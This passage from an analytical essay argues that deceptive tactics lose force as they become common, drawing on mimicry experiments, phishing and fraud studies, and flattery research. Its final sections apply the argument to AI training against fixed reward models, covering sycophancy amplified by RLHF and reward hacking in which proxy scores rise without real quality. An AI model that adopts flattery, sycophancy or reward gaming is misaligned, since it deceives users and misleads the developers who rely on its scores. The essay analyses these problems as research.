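A small k means a predator can miss many dinners and survive, which is the life-dinner principle. The ratio N_y/N_x represents the rare-enemy principle because it shrinks as predators become rarer.

Suppose that a and both death rates are 1, half of all attacks succeed and k is 0.1. The strength of selection on predators is then 0.33 however many there are. Selection on prey, as before, is 0.67 with one predator per prey animal but only 0.01 with one per hundred. Prey should therefore pull ahead at the first ratio, but predators have the advantage once there are more than 2.5 prey per predator. In nature, prey often outnumber their predators by far more than that.

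In a second model, McLean and colleagues let running speed evolve in both predators and prey, with the faster animal winning each encounter. Both could keep getting faster while the gap between them stayed the same. Where prey greatly outnumbered predators, nearly every attack could succeed. Prey never escaped nearly every attack, because predators that almost always failed came under strong pressure to improve. Selection also weakened on both sides once one was far ahead, since being slightly faster hardly helps a rabbit against a much faster fox. By the same reasoning, being slightly better at spotting forgeries hardly helps against one that is nearly perfect.

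McLean and colleagues suggested that relative numbers should matter in mimicry too, though they didn't model this. Their equations also leave out any drawback to speed and keep both populations at a constant size.

### Snakes that look venomous

Mimicry lets biologists test some of these ideas in the wild. In *Batesian mimicry*, a harmless species gains protection by resembling a dangerous one, called the *model*. Scarlet kingsnakes in the southeastern United States have red, black and yellow rings like those of the venomous coral snake, but they also live in places that have no coral snakes. If the rings deceive predators, they should protect kingsnakes only where coral snakes also live.

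David Pfennig, William Harcombe and Karin Pfennig tested this with imitation snakes made of modelling clay on S-shaped wires. UT Austin's *Snakes faking dangerous colors are protected only in coral snake habitat* (2001) gives the number as about 1,200, though Endeavors, a University of North Carolina magazine, says Harcombe made 1,600. Some replicas had a kingsnake's rings, some had the same colours in lengthwise stripes, and some were plain brown. The team set out all three kinds together at 40 sites in Arizona and the Carolinas, some with coral snakes and some without, and collected them several weeks later. Karin Pfennig identified attacks from the tooth marks without knowing where each replica had been.

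If predators had ignored the patterns, a third of the attacks would have been on ringed replicas. In the parts of Arizona where coral snakes live, the share was about 13 percent. Outside their range, it was about 50 percent in Arizona and 65 percent in North Carolina. Because the team compared replicas at the same site, having more predators at a site would not by itself have raised the ringed share. The striped replicas also make it unlikely that predators were just avoiding bright colours. Attacks on ringed replicas increased gradually towards the north and at higher altitudes, as coral snakes became rarer. Some of the Arizona sites were within about three miles of each other.

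Outside the coral snake's range, the rings seem to increase a kingsnake's risk of attack, because predators attacked ringed replicas more often than chance would predict. The result shows that a deceptive signal loses its power as the honest version becomes rare, which raises the deceptive share among lookalikes just as more deceivers would. But the team didn't vary the number of kingsnakes, so the result doesn't separately show what happens when mimics multiply and the number of models stays the same.

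### Imperfect mimics in two forests

*Frequency dependence shapes the adaptive landscape of imperfect Batesian mimicry* (Finkbeiner, Salazar and colleagues, 2018) came closer to measuring the balance between mimics and models by comparing two species of tropical butterfly. *Adelpha iphiclus* is probably distasteful to birds, because its caterpillars feed on plants that are likely to be toxic. *Adelpha serpa*, which feeds mostly on harmless plants, looks almost the same, but the white bands on its wings reflect light slightly differently.

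The researchers made paper butterflies with soft clay bodies, set them out at 100 places in a Costa Rican forest and 100 in an Ecuadorian forest, and checked them for beak marks over four days. Each forest had 500 replicas of each species, including *Junonia evarete*, an edible butterfly with a different pattern.

| | Costa Rica | Ecuador |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded models and mimics | 36 and 22 | 84 and 1 |
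| Attacks on replicas of the model | 30 | 10 |
| Attacks on replicas of the mimic | 56 | 9 |
| Attacks on replicas of the edible butterfly | 52 | 17 |

In Costa Rica, where mimics made up 38 percent of mimics and models combined, birds attacked the mimic nearly twice as often as the model and about as often as the ordinary edible butterfly. In Ecuador, where mimics were very rare, birds attacked the mimic and model about equally. The mimic was safer in Ecuador even though its white bands matched the model's less closely than in Costa Rica.

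Mimicry can break down when predators come to distrust the warning or when they learn to tell the mimic from the model. Predators that distrusted the warning would attack both. In Costa Rica, predators still avoided the model, so they must have told the two apart. This would make sense if learning a subtle difference is worthwhile only where mimics are common enough to provide many meals.

But with only two forests, the comparison can't establish that the proportion of mimics caused the difference. Birds in Ecuador attacked far fewer replicas of any species, perhaps because there were fewer birds or more other food. Finkbeiner and colleagues thought low statistical power was unlikely to explain the equal attack rates, but with 10 attacks against 9 they could have missed a modest difference. They also hadn't tested the butterflies' toxicity. The Costa Rican count covers 18 months, but from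 January to March 2016, around the start of the experiment there, the researchers recorded 12 adult mimics and one adult model. The birds may therefore have recently met many more mimics than the overall figures suggest.

Deception does not seem to fail at any single proportion of mimics. In a 1960 experiment that Finkbeiner and colleagues cite, captive starlings kept avoiding edible mealworms that resembled distasteful ones even when 60 percent were mimics. The breaking point should depend on how closely the mimic resembles its model, how unpleasant a mistake is and how hungry the predator is. When a mistake is painful, predators avoid even mediocre mimics, much as people are justified in rejecting mail on weak evidence when fraud would be costly.

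Numerous models may also help mimicry get started. A harmless animal is unlikely to acquire a perfect disguise in one step, and predators would easily detect a rough copy where they had reason to look closely. Kikuchi and Pfennig (2009), in *High-model abundance may permit the gradual evolution of Batesian mimicry*, tested whether imperfect copies could survive long enough to improve when models were abundant. Other work cited by Finkbeiner and colleagues, on damselflies and snakes, suggests that mimics resemble their models more closely where mimics are relatively common. Deceivers that multiply may therefore develop better disguises while becoming less successful, and the quality of the disguise alone would not reveal the drop in success.

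### Warning colours that gain from being common

Honest warnings, like the bright colours of poisonous frogs, should instead work better as they become more common, which *Diversity in warning coloration* calls "strength in numbers". Suppose the birds in a valley must kill 100 butterflies with a given pattern before they all learn to avoid it. Each butterfly with the pattern has a 1 percent chance of being killed while the birds learn if 10,000 share it, but a 50 percent chance if only 200 do.

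In *Warning signals are under positive frequency-dependent selection in nature*, Chouteau, Arias and Joron tested this in the Amazon, where several groups of distasteful butterflies live side by side, each with its own warning pattern. They placed soft replicas of the butterflies in different localities and concluded that a pattern protects butterflies better when it is common.

The size of the advantage is harder to measure. *Balanced polymorphisms and their divergence in a Heliconius butterfly* compares attacks on familiar local patterns with attacks on unfamiliar ones. Predators attacked 36 to 37 percent of live butterflies with unfamiliar patterns and none with local ones. They attacked 5 to 11.5 percent of artificial butterflies with unfamiliar patterns and 4 to 6.5 percent of those with local ones. Replicas don't crawl, flap or fly, so predators lack some of the cues they normally use.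 Experiments with paper butterflies and clay snakes may likewise show the direction of an effect more reliably than its strength.

A mimic that becomes common harms its model as well as other mimics, because each edible butterfly a bird samples makes the warning pattern less effective for every butterfly that has it. Honest signallers therefore benefit from becoming harder to copy.

### What people do differently

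Much of the animal evidence concerns defences that animals don't have to learn. A predator that attacks a coral snake may not survive to avoid the next one, and Endeavors reported that some predators avoid the pattern from birth. An inborn defence can strengthen or fade only as some animals leave more offspring than others. Birds do learn to avoid distasteful prey, and Finkbeiner and colleagues cite evidence that predators can remember a bad experience for more than a year.

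People also learn from warnings, which weaken the rare-enemy effect. A rabbit gains little protection when a fox catches another rabbit in the next valley, whereas one victim's account of a new fraud can alert thousands of people. DeLiema and colleagues found lower losses among people who had already heard of a scam, which would fit this. But someone has to notice the fraud and think it worth reporting, so a rare trick that takes small sums could still escape attention. Warnings can also make people more suspicious than the true share of deceptive messages justifies. If people become equally suspicious of honest messages, the deceiver keeps a relative advantage even as everyone's success declines.

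Unlike kingsnakes, people can also change the signals they send. Kingsnakes still have rings where no coral snakes live, which the 2001 experiment could not fully explain. A fraudster whose script has stopped working can write another the same day. A human tactic may therefore become rare even though some people would still fall for it, because its users have found something that works better.

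## Which tactics wore out on people and which did not

Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign routinely dropped email tactics as they wore out. The campaign raised $690 million online, mostly through fundraising emails. Before a big mailing, according to Joshua Green's report for Bloomberg Businessweek (2012), the staff often tested as many as 18 versions, which differed in subject line, message, layout or the sum requested, and then sent the winner to tens of millions of subscribers. The subject line "I will be outspent" beat 17 others and raised more than $2.6 million. Mild swearing did well, and so did ugly design, such as giant fonts and yellow highlighting. But "eventually the novelty wore off, and we had to go back and retest," said Amelia Showalter, the campaign's director of digital analytics.

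Donations are a better measure of decline than opinions, but the cause of the decline is less clear. The same people kept getting the same trick from the same sender, so a subject line could have gone stale even if no other campaign had used it. Green's report doesn't compare the June subscribers with people who joined the list in October, which would have separated the two explanations. The newcomers should still have responded to a line if the June subscribers were tired of it only because they had seen it themselves, but not if it had lost its force because every campaign was using something similar. Supporters' interest probably also rose as the election approached, which could have hidden some of the decline.

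Some of the apparent fading may have been due to chance. Suppose 18 subject lines are equally good, and each brings in 100 donations on average from a test group. By luck, the best of the 18 will typically bring in about 118. If the campaign then sends that line to a similar group, it should expect about 100. The line will seem to have lost 15 percent of its power even though readers haven't tired of it. This effect shrinks as the test groups get larger, but Green's report doesn't give their size.

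Two of the campaign's other findings suggest that particular devices wore out more than email as a whole did. Toby Fallsgraff, the email director, said that "Hey" was probably the best subject line of the whole campaign, and that the most successful lines were ones a person might see from anyone else in the inbox. "Hey" resembled many honest messages, much as a mimic benefits when the species it resembles is abundant. Fallsgraff also said that the data "didn't show any negative consequences to sending more", even with 18 or 20 writers working nearly every waking hour. But the campaign had little reason to measure any harm to the next candidate who wrote to the same people, and senders who share recipients can exhaust their willingness to respond, much as phishers can exhaust a shared pool of victims.

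### Advertisements and urgent offers

Advertisers call this kind of decline *wear-out*, and they have mostly studied it in people who see the same advertisement repeatedly. Schmidt and Eisend (2015), in *Advertising Repetition*, pooled experiments of this kind. Attitudes to the brand were most favourable at about ten exposures, while memory was still improving at the eighth. Because these experiments test repeated exposure to one advertisement, they can't show whether a style of advertising fails on someone new to it because it is already widely used.

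In 1994, about 44 percent of the people who saw an early web banner, an AT&T advertisement on the magazine site HotWired, reportedly clicked on it. Typical click rates later fell to well under 1 percent. Much of the decline seems to have happened because banners became common. People learned where banners appear and stopped looking there, and each new banner had to compete with many others. But the audience changed as well. The web's first users were enthusiasts who would click on almost anything out of curiosity, and nobody knows how many of them would have clicked on a second banner.

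Claims of scarcity and urgency ("only two rooms left") should wear out quickly, since anyone who returns the next day can see the rooms are still available. In 2019, the market researcher Simon Shaw described a survey of British adults that covered such claims on hotel-booking sites, as well as claims about how many other people were looking. About two-thirds took them as sales pressure, and only about one in six believed them. But the survey measured whether people recognised the tactic, and a traveller who suspects the claim is false may still book the room to be safe.

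Behavioural evidence comes mainly from the mock phishing emails that companies send their own staff. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 related companies for a year. Emails that demanded urgent action or invoked authority were no more likely to succeed than others, while requests that appealed to helpfulness or seemed to come from inside the company succeeded slightly more often. Tóth and colleagues suggest that staff had become familiar with urgent demands.

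That explanation is plausible, but a tactic that doesn't work now may never have worked. In the same study, all the cues lost effectiveness at a similar rate over the year. If the simulations had taught people about urgency in particular, urgent emails should have lost effectiveness faster than the rest. Urgency might have worn out before the study began, after years of real phishing, but showing that would require measurements from those years.

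### Why a notorious fraud persists

In an advance-fee fraud, the sender promises the victim a fortune and then asks for money to release it. The version in which the fortune is stuck in Nigeria is so notorious that it has become a joke. One might expect the senders to have moved the fortune to Switzerland by now. Yet on a website that catalogues these emails, 51 percent named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34 percent named another West African country, according to Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*

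Herley's explanation starts from the fraudster's costs. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long correspondence, and most people who reply will back out before they pay. Let d now be the share of people who would pay in the end, G the net profit from one of them and C the cost of the work wasted on anyone else. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if

d > C/(G + C)

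If a fraudster gains 99 times as much from each person who pays as they lose on each person who doesn't, at least one in a hundred of the people they pursue must pay for the scam to break even. The fraudster can't see who is gullible, but can use the first email to screen people. Those who have heard of the scam, search for it online, or ask a sensible relative will not reply to a story about a Nigerian prince, so those who do reply are much more likely to pay.

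Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fraudster spends $20 in labour corresponding with each person who replies to an email, and that each victim pays $2,000. A plausible email draws 10,000 replies and 50 payments, so the fraudster takes in $100,000 but spends $200,000. An absurd email draws only 500 replies and 20 payments, so the fraudster takes in $40,000, spends $10,000 and makes a profit of $30,000, despite having 60 percent fewer victims.

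The fraud's survival is therefore consistent with negative frequency dependence. The success rate per email may have fallen a long way as the story became famous, but the fraudster can still make money because people who recognise the story take up none of the fraudster's time, much as Doctorow's slot machines survive the players who get bored. This argument assumes that replying takes labour. If software could conduct the correspondence for almost nothing, the fraudster would have little reason to discourage anyone from replying, and a more plausible story would make more money.

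Notoriety can still hurt the fraudster badly when it makes victims harder to find. In one of Herley's examples, the gain from a success is nine times the cost of a failure, and the attacker can rank a random victim above a random non-victim 90 percent of the time. The most profitable strategy reaches 82 percent of potential victims when they make up one in ten people, but only 34 percent when they make up one in a hundred, because the attacker has to be choosier. A tenfold drop in potential victims therefore cuts the number of actual victims about 24-fold.

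Herley's explanation rests more on economic reasoning than on data about fraudsters. Nobody has randomly varied the country named in real scam emails and compared the profits. People who submit scam emails to a catalogue may favour the ones that are easiest to recognise, which would exaggerate the share that mention Nigeria. Fraudsters may also mention Nigeria simply because they copy old scripts. Still, the explanation shows why a trick that almost everyone can spot might remain worth using.

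Tactics also persist because the audience keeps changing. Suppose a million people a year start using email and each takes two years on average to hear of the scam. At any time, about two million people won't have heard of it, even if everyone else has. A fraudster who needs only a few dozen victims can keep finding them among the newcomers.

### Phishing tests at work

Employers have tried to speed up the learning by sending simulated phishing emails. An employee who clicks on the link usually sees a page immediately that explains the trick. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested this training on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California, over eight months in 2023. They randomly assigned people to one of four kinds of training page or to a control group that saw only an error message after clicking.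 Everyone received one simulated email a month, and different groups got the ten *lures*, or cover stories, in different orders. The table shows the share of recipients who clicked on each of seven lures.

| Lure | Control group | Trained groups, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Problem with login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Enrolment for staff benefits | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
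| Building evacuation plan | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Change to dress code | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
| Change to vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

The choice of lure affected click rates far more than the training did. Across all ten lures, trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, whereas people fell for the vacation notice about 17 times as often as for the password reset. The trial can't establish whether password warnings have worn out because they are so familiar from real phishing, while vacation notices are still fresh. News about vacation may just interest more people, and nobody tried the same emails on a workforce that had never seen a fake password warning.

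The training did so little partly because people hardly looked at it. More than half of the visits to a training page ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24 percent of the sessions. Those who finished an interactive lesson had about 19 percent lower odds of failing later tests than others assigned that kind of lesson, but they had chosen to finish it and may have been more careful to begin with. The share of staff who had clicked at least once rose from about 10 percent after the first month to 56 percent after the eighth, so resisting one lure, such as a fake parking fine, evidently did little to prepare people for another, such as a fake dress code.

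*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) found much the same among 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. The researchers rated each lure on a scale from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), based on how many visible mistakes the email contains and how well its story fits the recipient's work. Employees clicked on 7 percent of the easy lures and 15 percent of the hard ones. Neither lectures nor lectures with exercises made a significant difference. But the control group had only 462 people. If about 10 percent of them clicked, the margin of error for that group alone would be nearly 3 percentage points either way, so the study could easily have missed an effect as small as the one at the hospital.

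In a larger study by NIST and the retailer Walmart, *Phish Out of Water* (Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 cues that might give a phishing email away. The cues were of five types, and the emails went to more than 50,000 Walmart employees, of whom 7.22 percent clicked and 16.81 percent reported the email. Preliminary results from a follow-up survey of nearly 3,000 people suggest that clicking did not differ between the types of cue. The study didn't test training, so it doesn't show whether Walmart's staff were learning. If the preliminary result holds, the kind of mistake a fraudster makes may matter less than whether the reader expects the email's story, which would fit the success of the vacation notice.

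Tóth and colleagues had more encouraging results with mandatory training. Over the year, the share of simulated attacks that succeeded fell from 8.5 percent to about 4.2 percent. But they had no untrained group for comparison, and the emails changed from month to month. Success rates for individual emails ranged from zero to 36 percent, so a run of weaker emails could have produced much of the decline.

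They also report that about 70 percent of the people who fell for one email never fell for another, and treat this as a sign that the feedback worked. But chance alone could produce a figure that high. Each person received about ten emails, and about 5.1 percent of the emails succeeded. If everyone had been equally gullible and nobody had learned anything, about 78 percent of the people who were fooled would have been fooled only once.

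Being fooled might even make the next mistake more likely. In 17 simulated phishing campaigns at a university between 2016 and 2020, employees who had clicked on one email had a 20 percent chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9 percent for those who had not. Most of the gap exists because some people are always more likely to click. After adjusting for this, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, estimated that a click and the lesson that followed raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They suggest that a mistake without consequences may embolden people.

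The increase was greatest when the next email used the same means of persuasion. By the method that gave the higher estimate, it was 11.1 points when the two emails relied on identical cues, such as authority or curiosity, and 4.1 points when they shared none. If people had learned to resist the trick that fooled them, the increase should have been smaller when the cues matched. Urgent emails were among those most likely to be followed by another click, which counts against the idea that urgency has worn out. But someone especially susceptible to urgent requests would tend to click on two in a row regardless of the lesson, and adjusting for general gullibility doesn't remove that effect. The lesson's content may also matter, since the estimated increase nearly vanished when the lesson combined an appeal to emotion with a clear instruction to report suspicious emails.

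Unlike the laboratory experiments on phishing prevalence, these field studies did not vary how common attacks were. They also concern what happens after an email reaches its recipient, and filters block many emails before then. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) reports that UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month and that its filter blocks half of them. If a scam caught fewer of the hospital's staff each year, the filter alone might explain the decline.

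The trial there nearly led to this mistake. The security team had told the email system to let the simulated attacks through, but in two of the months a settings error made it quarantine nearly all of those meant for one control group. Anyone who looked only at the clicks would have thought these untrained employees had suddenly become almost immune to phishing. Ho and colleagues found the error and excluded the data.

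### Repetition, crowds and flattery

Some tactics work better with repetition. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked students to rate how likely 60 plausible statements were to be true, in three sessions two weeks apart. Twenty statements appeared in every session. On a seven-point scale, their average rating rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7, while ratings of the new statements stayed about the same. Psychologists call this the *illusory truth effect*, because repetition makes false statements more believable as well as true ones. Fazio and colleagues (2015) later found the effect even for statements that contradicted something the participants knew.

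A rumour therefore gains from being common, at least until someone checks it. But the tactic of repetition may not gain from being common, because no claim would sound more familiar than its rivals if every advertiser and politician repeated every claim equally often. The advertising experiments also suggest that repetition can make people dislike a slogan, yet may keep improving their memory of it long after the dislike begins.

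People also copy one another, which marketers exploit as *social proof*. Milgram, Bickman and Berkowitz (1969) planted people on a busy New York pavement to stare up at a sixth-floor window. The share of passers-by who stopped rose from 4 percent when one person stared to 40 percent when 15 did, so the tactic worked better as more people took part. Copying a crowd is usually sensible, because if 15 people are looking at the same place, there is probably something to see.

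But making a crowd larger is different from making fake crowds more common. If psychologists had planted people to stare on every corner in Manhattan, New Yorkers would presumably have learned to walk past. The same distinction applies to paid reviews and invented sales figures. A product with 1,000 good reviews is more persuasive than one with ten, but each additional fake makes every review, including the honest ones, a little less informative. Larger numbers may therefore strengthen social proof as long as most crowds are real.

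Flattery is a different sort of exception because it can work even when people recognise it. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta gave people a leaflet in which a department store praised their fashion sense. Participants overwhelmingly recognised the praise as flattery with an ulterior motive, according to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*. In one experiment described by their university, HKUST (2010), participants chose between a coupon from the flattering store and one from a store that had not flattered them. Among those who chose immediately, 54 percent took the flattering store's coupon, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Among those who chose three days later, 80 percent did.

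Chan and Sengupta explain the result by distinguishing two attitudes, a quick, favourable reaction to the praise and the considered judgment that it is insincere. The judgment corrects the first reaction but doesn't erase it, so the reaction can still affect a choice when people no longer have the correction in mind. In a related experiment, people who had to answer each question within five seconds rated the store more favourably than people who could take their time. When participants first wrote about a good quality of their own, the flattery no longer produced the favourable reaction, perhaps because they needed the compliment less.

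These experiments show that recognising a compliment as flattery may not protect people from it. Participants were flattered only once, so the experiments don't show whether flattery weakens with repetition. At least one of the studies was small, with 55 students, according to HKUST. Flattery could still wear out through repetition, but only if people's quick reaction to it faded.

### What makes a tactic wear out

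Judging from these cases, four conditions seem to separate the tactics that faded from those that lasted. No experiment has varied all four.

People need clear feedback after being fooled if they are to learn to resist a tactic. A supporter who opened an email titled "Hey" learned within seconds that it was a request for money. Someone who believes a repeated falsehood may never learn that it was false, and a customer who chooses the flattering store will probably credit the clothes. The hospital's training pages showed that prompt feedback isn't enough, because people also have to pay attention to it and connect it with the next attempt.

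People make that connection more easily when the tactic has a recognisable cue that honest messages seldom share. Offers of Nigerian fortunes have such a cue, as do banners at the top of web pages. A fake vacation notice may have none, because real notices ask the same people to click on the same kind of link. Knowing that such notices can be fake doesn't help an employee much in deciding which one to open. "Hey" probably lasted longer than the swearing for a similar reason.

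A tactic also wears out only if people can resist it easily and with little risk. They can ignore a banner or delete a fundraising email without effort or penalty. But ignoring a notice from the personnel department might mean missing a deadline, and a traveller who disregards an "only two rooms left" warning may lose the room. There may be no simple way to resist flattery, because it is harder to decide not to be pleased by a compliment than to decide to distrust it.

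Finally, the audience has to stay much the same, or people who haven't learned will keep replacing those who have. Obama's subscribers were a fairly stable audience over a few months. At the companies that Tóth and colleagues studied, recent recruits made up less than 10 percent of the workforce during hiring periods but accounted for about a quarter of successful attacks, so a newcomer was at least three times as likely as a colleague to be fooled. Some of them may have known a lot about phishing but not what the company's real emails looked like.

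## Why training against a fixed evaluator carries no cost for overuse

Obama's subscribers grew tired of a subject line after a few emails. A reward model's score doesn't fall with repetition in this way, because its only inputs are a request and an answer. For the reward to reflect overuse, it would have to be a function r(y, x) of both the output y and the prevalence x of the tactic it uses. A fixed evaluator computes r(y, x₀), where x₀ is the tactic's prevalence when raters gave their judgments.

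### The missing term

Take again the invented tactic that succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − x), against 0.15 for an honest message, but suppose that a single AI model now writes all the messages. If s(x) is the tactic's success rate and h the success rate of honest messages, the model's average success is

V(x) = x·s(x) + (1 − x)·h

A small increase in x changes that average at the rate

V′(x) = s(x) − h + x·s′(x)

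The difference s(x) − h is the gain from turning one more honest message into a deceptive one. The term x·s′(x) is the prevalence loss, because each extra use slightly weakens the tactic in every message that already uses it. With the invented numbers, V′(x) is 0.45 − 1.2x, so a sole sender that counted the loss would use the tactic in 37.5 percent of messages. It would succeed about 23 percent of the time, versus 15 percent if it were always honest.

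Many independent senders would raise use of the tactic to 75 percent, but they would at least notice s(x) falling. Training against a fixed evaluator removes even that signal. If the tactic was almost unknown when raters judged it, the evaluator scores it at 0.6 however common it becomes. The apparent gain from one more use therefore stays at 0.45, and training pushes use towards 100 percent.

| Share of messages using the tactic | Average success according to the fixed evaluator | Average success once people have learned |
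|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 37.5% | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 75% | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| 99% | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0 |

Someone who watched only the training scores would see steady improvement and might mistake the slowdown near the end for a natural limit. Progress slows because training algorithms typically reinforce an answer according to how far its score exceeds the policy's average, and that margin shrinks from 0.45 to zero as the average catches up. The margin never becomes negative, so nothing pushes use of the tactic back down.

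A fixed evaluator doesn't always encourage overuse. If 75 percent of messages had already used the tactic when raters judged it, they would have scored it no higher than honesty, and training would not have pushed its use up or down. If the tactic had been even more common, training would have eliminated it, even though it would have worked well again once it was rare. The danger of overuse is therefore greatest for tactics that raters had rarely seen.

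Training can also narrow a policy's repertoire when several tactics work equally well. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to the standard objective, which weights each outcome's reward by the outcome's own probability. If p is an outcome's probability and a is how far its reward exceeds the average, the ratio between outcomes i and j changes as

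d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j

If two opening lines are equally good and both beat the alternatives, the one the policy already uses more often gets the larger update and pulls further ahead. To correct this, Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the outcome's frequency. In a simulated grid with four equally good regions, the usual method settled mostly on one, while the corrected method covered all four.

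The division adds an artificial prevalence term whose size doesn't depend on how people react. Dividing makes each outcome's share proportional to its reward, so with scores of 0.6 and 0.15, the invented tactic would end up in 80 percent of messages, more than twice the share that would be best for a sole sender.

### What the penalty for drifting does

Under the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the policy maximises its average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far its output probabilities have moved. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) gives the exact solution for an idealised policy that can take any set of probabilities:

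best probability of y ∝ starting probability of y × exp(r(y)/β)

Suppose the starting model uses the invented tactic 1 percent of the time and β is 0.05. The reward advantage of 0.45 multiplies the odds of using the tactic by e⁹, or about 8,100. Odds of 1 to 99 become about 82 to 1, so the tactic appears in about 99 percent of messages.

A heavier penalty does restrain the tactic, cutting its share of messages to about 48 percent with β at 0.1 and 9 percent with β at 0.2. A β of about 0.11 would match the sole sender's best share of 37.5 percent, but only by coincidence. If the starting model had used the tactic 10 percent of the time, the same β would allow it in about 87 percent of messages. The penalty depends on the starting model's habits, not on the audience's tolerance, so it restrains a useful new habit as much as an irritating one. If the reward had fallen as the tactic became more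 common, as it should, even the light penalty of 0.05 would have left the tactic in only about 23 percent of messages.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use this solution in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to work out when training makes a policy more sycophantic, meaning more likely to endorse a user's false belief. Sycophancy rises exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher among answers that agree with the user than among answers that correct the mistake. The change is also proportional to x₀(1 − x₀), where x₀ is now the starting share of agreeing answers, so a model that never agreed with a false belief before training would not begin to do so.

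Shapira and colleagues took questions in which a user suggests something false and, for each one, generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and rarer on the others. A fixed evaluator can therefore push a tactic towards opposite extremes depending on the request.

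Their proposed remedy subtracts just enough from the score of agreeing answers to keep sycophancy from rising. The deduction would be 0.45 for the invented tactic. The remedy works only for tactics that developers already know about and can detect reliably, and the deduction stays the same no matter how weary the public becomes.

### Models that change the data they meet

Computer scientists have a general theory of models whose use changes the data they were built to fit. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) write D(θ) for the data that result from using a model with parameters θ. They distinguish the model that best fits the old data from two others. A *stable* model is the best fit to the data its own use produces, so retraining on those data would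 return the same model. A *performative optimum* has the lowest error when each candidate model is tested on the data its own use would produce.

Their example is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. A feature X is either 1 or −1, the forecast chance of heads is ½ + θX, and the true chance is ½ + μX + εθX, where ε is the forecast's influence on the coin. The best θ for data unaffected by the forecast is μ. The stable value is μ/(1 − ε), and the performative optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε). The three values are equal only when ε is zero; if μ and ε are both 0.2, they are 0.2, 0.25 and 0.33.

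The invented tactic fits the same scheme if failure to persuade counts as the error. Training against a fixed evaluator optimizes for the old data, in which hardly anyone had met the tactic, so the best policy is to use it in every message. The stable share is 75 percent, since both kinds of message then succeed equally often and no other mixture would do better with that audience. The performative optimum is 37.5 percent, the best share for a sole sender. Retraining the reward model might move the policy towards the stable share, though Perdomo and colleagues show that repeated retraining can fail to converge.

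The theory makes the simplifying assumption that using the same model at two different times produces the same data, but people remember what they have seen before. If a policy praised every question, users on the day of release would seldom have heard such praise from a machine, so its success would be close to what the evaluator predicted. The fall to zero would come later, and an early trial could miss it.

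### Whether a learner would hold back

Even a policy that learned from live users might not save a tactic for later. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, and *hidden* if the learner acts as though the incentive weren't there. A fixed evaluator creates no incentive to ration a tactic, because overuse never lowers the score. With live users the incentive would be present, but it could stay hidden from an algorithm that optimises only the immediate reward.

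Krueger and colleagues tested this with a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns 0.5 more in the current round but reduces the next round's reward by 1. A program that always defects averages −0.5 a round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Overusing a persuasive tactic is much the same, since it helps the current message but weakens later ones.

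Ordinary learning algorithms, set to maximise only the current round's reward, almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated even though the reward hadn't changed, because selection favoured learners whose earlier moves left them better off. A different algorithm, Q-learning, also kept cooperating in three of five runs without this selection, so it can be hard to predict which learners will respond to an incentive their designers meant to hide.

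Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service gave a less reassuring result. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. Because the researchers built the articles' influence on readers into the simulation, it can't show how strong that influence is in real life. It does show that a learner that benefits from its long-run effects on an audience may change the audience instead of exercising restraint.

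A company that compares versions of a chatbot and keeps whichever one retains more users is running a slow selection process of this kind. Selection could favour a version that flatters sparingly if each comparison lasted long enough for users to tire of flattery, but a comparison lasting a few days would probably favour one that flatters often.

### What two reward models rewarded

The calculations so far suggest that a policy will adopt what its evaluator overrates but not what the evaluator fails to detect. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested something close to this with small open models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. They trained policies from two families, Qwen and Llama, against two proxy reward models, one from each family. The two proxies were equally accurate, each picking the better of two answers about 80 percent of the time. The researchers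 measured true quality with a "gold reward", the average of two larger reward models' scores. They trained each of the four pairings three times, for 600 steps, with a penalty for drifting.

The proxy scores rose throughout, while quality levelled off. To measure the difference, Wang and colleagues calculated

unbacked share = 1 − (gain in gold reward)/(gain in proxy reward)

with both gains in standard deviations. At the end, 41 to 66 percent of the proxy gain had no quality behind it. In one run that paired a Qwen policy with the Qwen proxy, the unbacked share was 7 percent at step 50 and 39 percent at step 600, and quality had stopped rising at step 370. Quality hardly fell afterwards, which the researchers attribute to the drift penalty.

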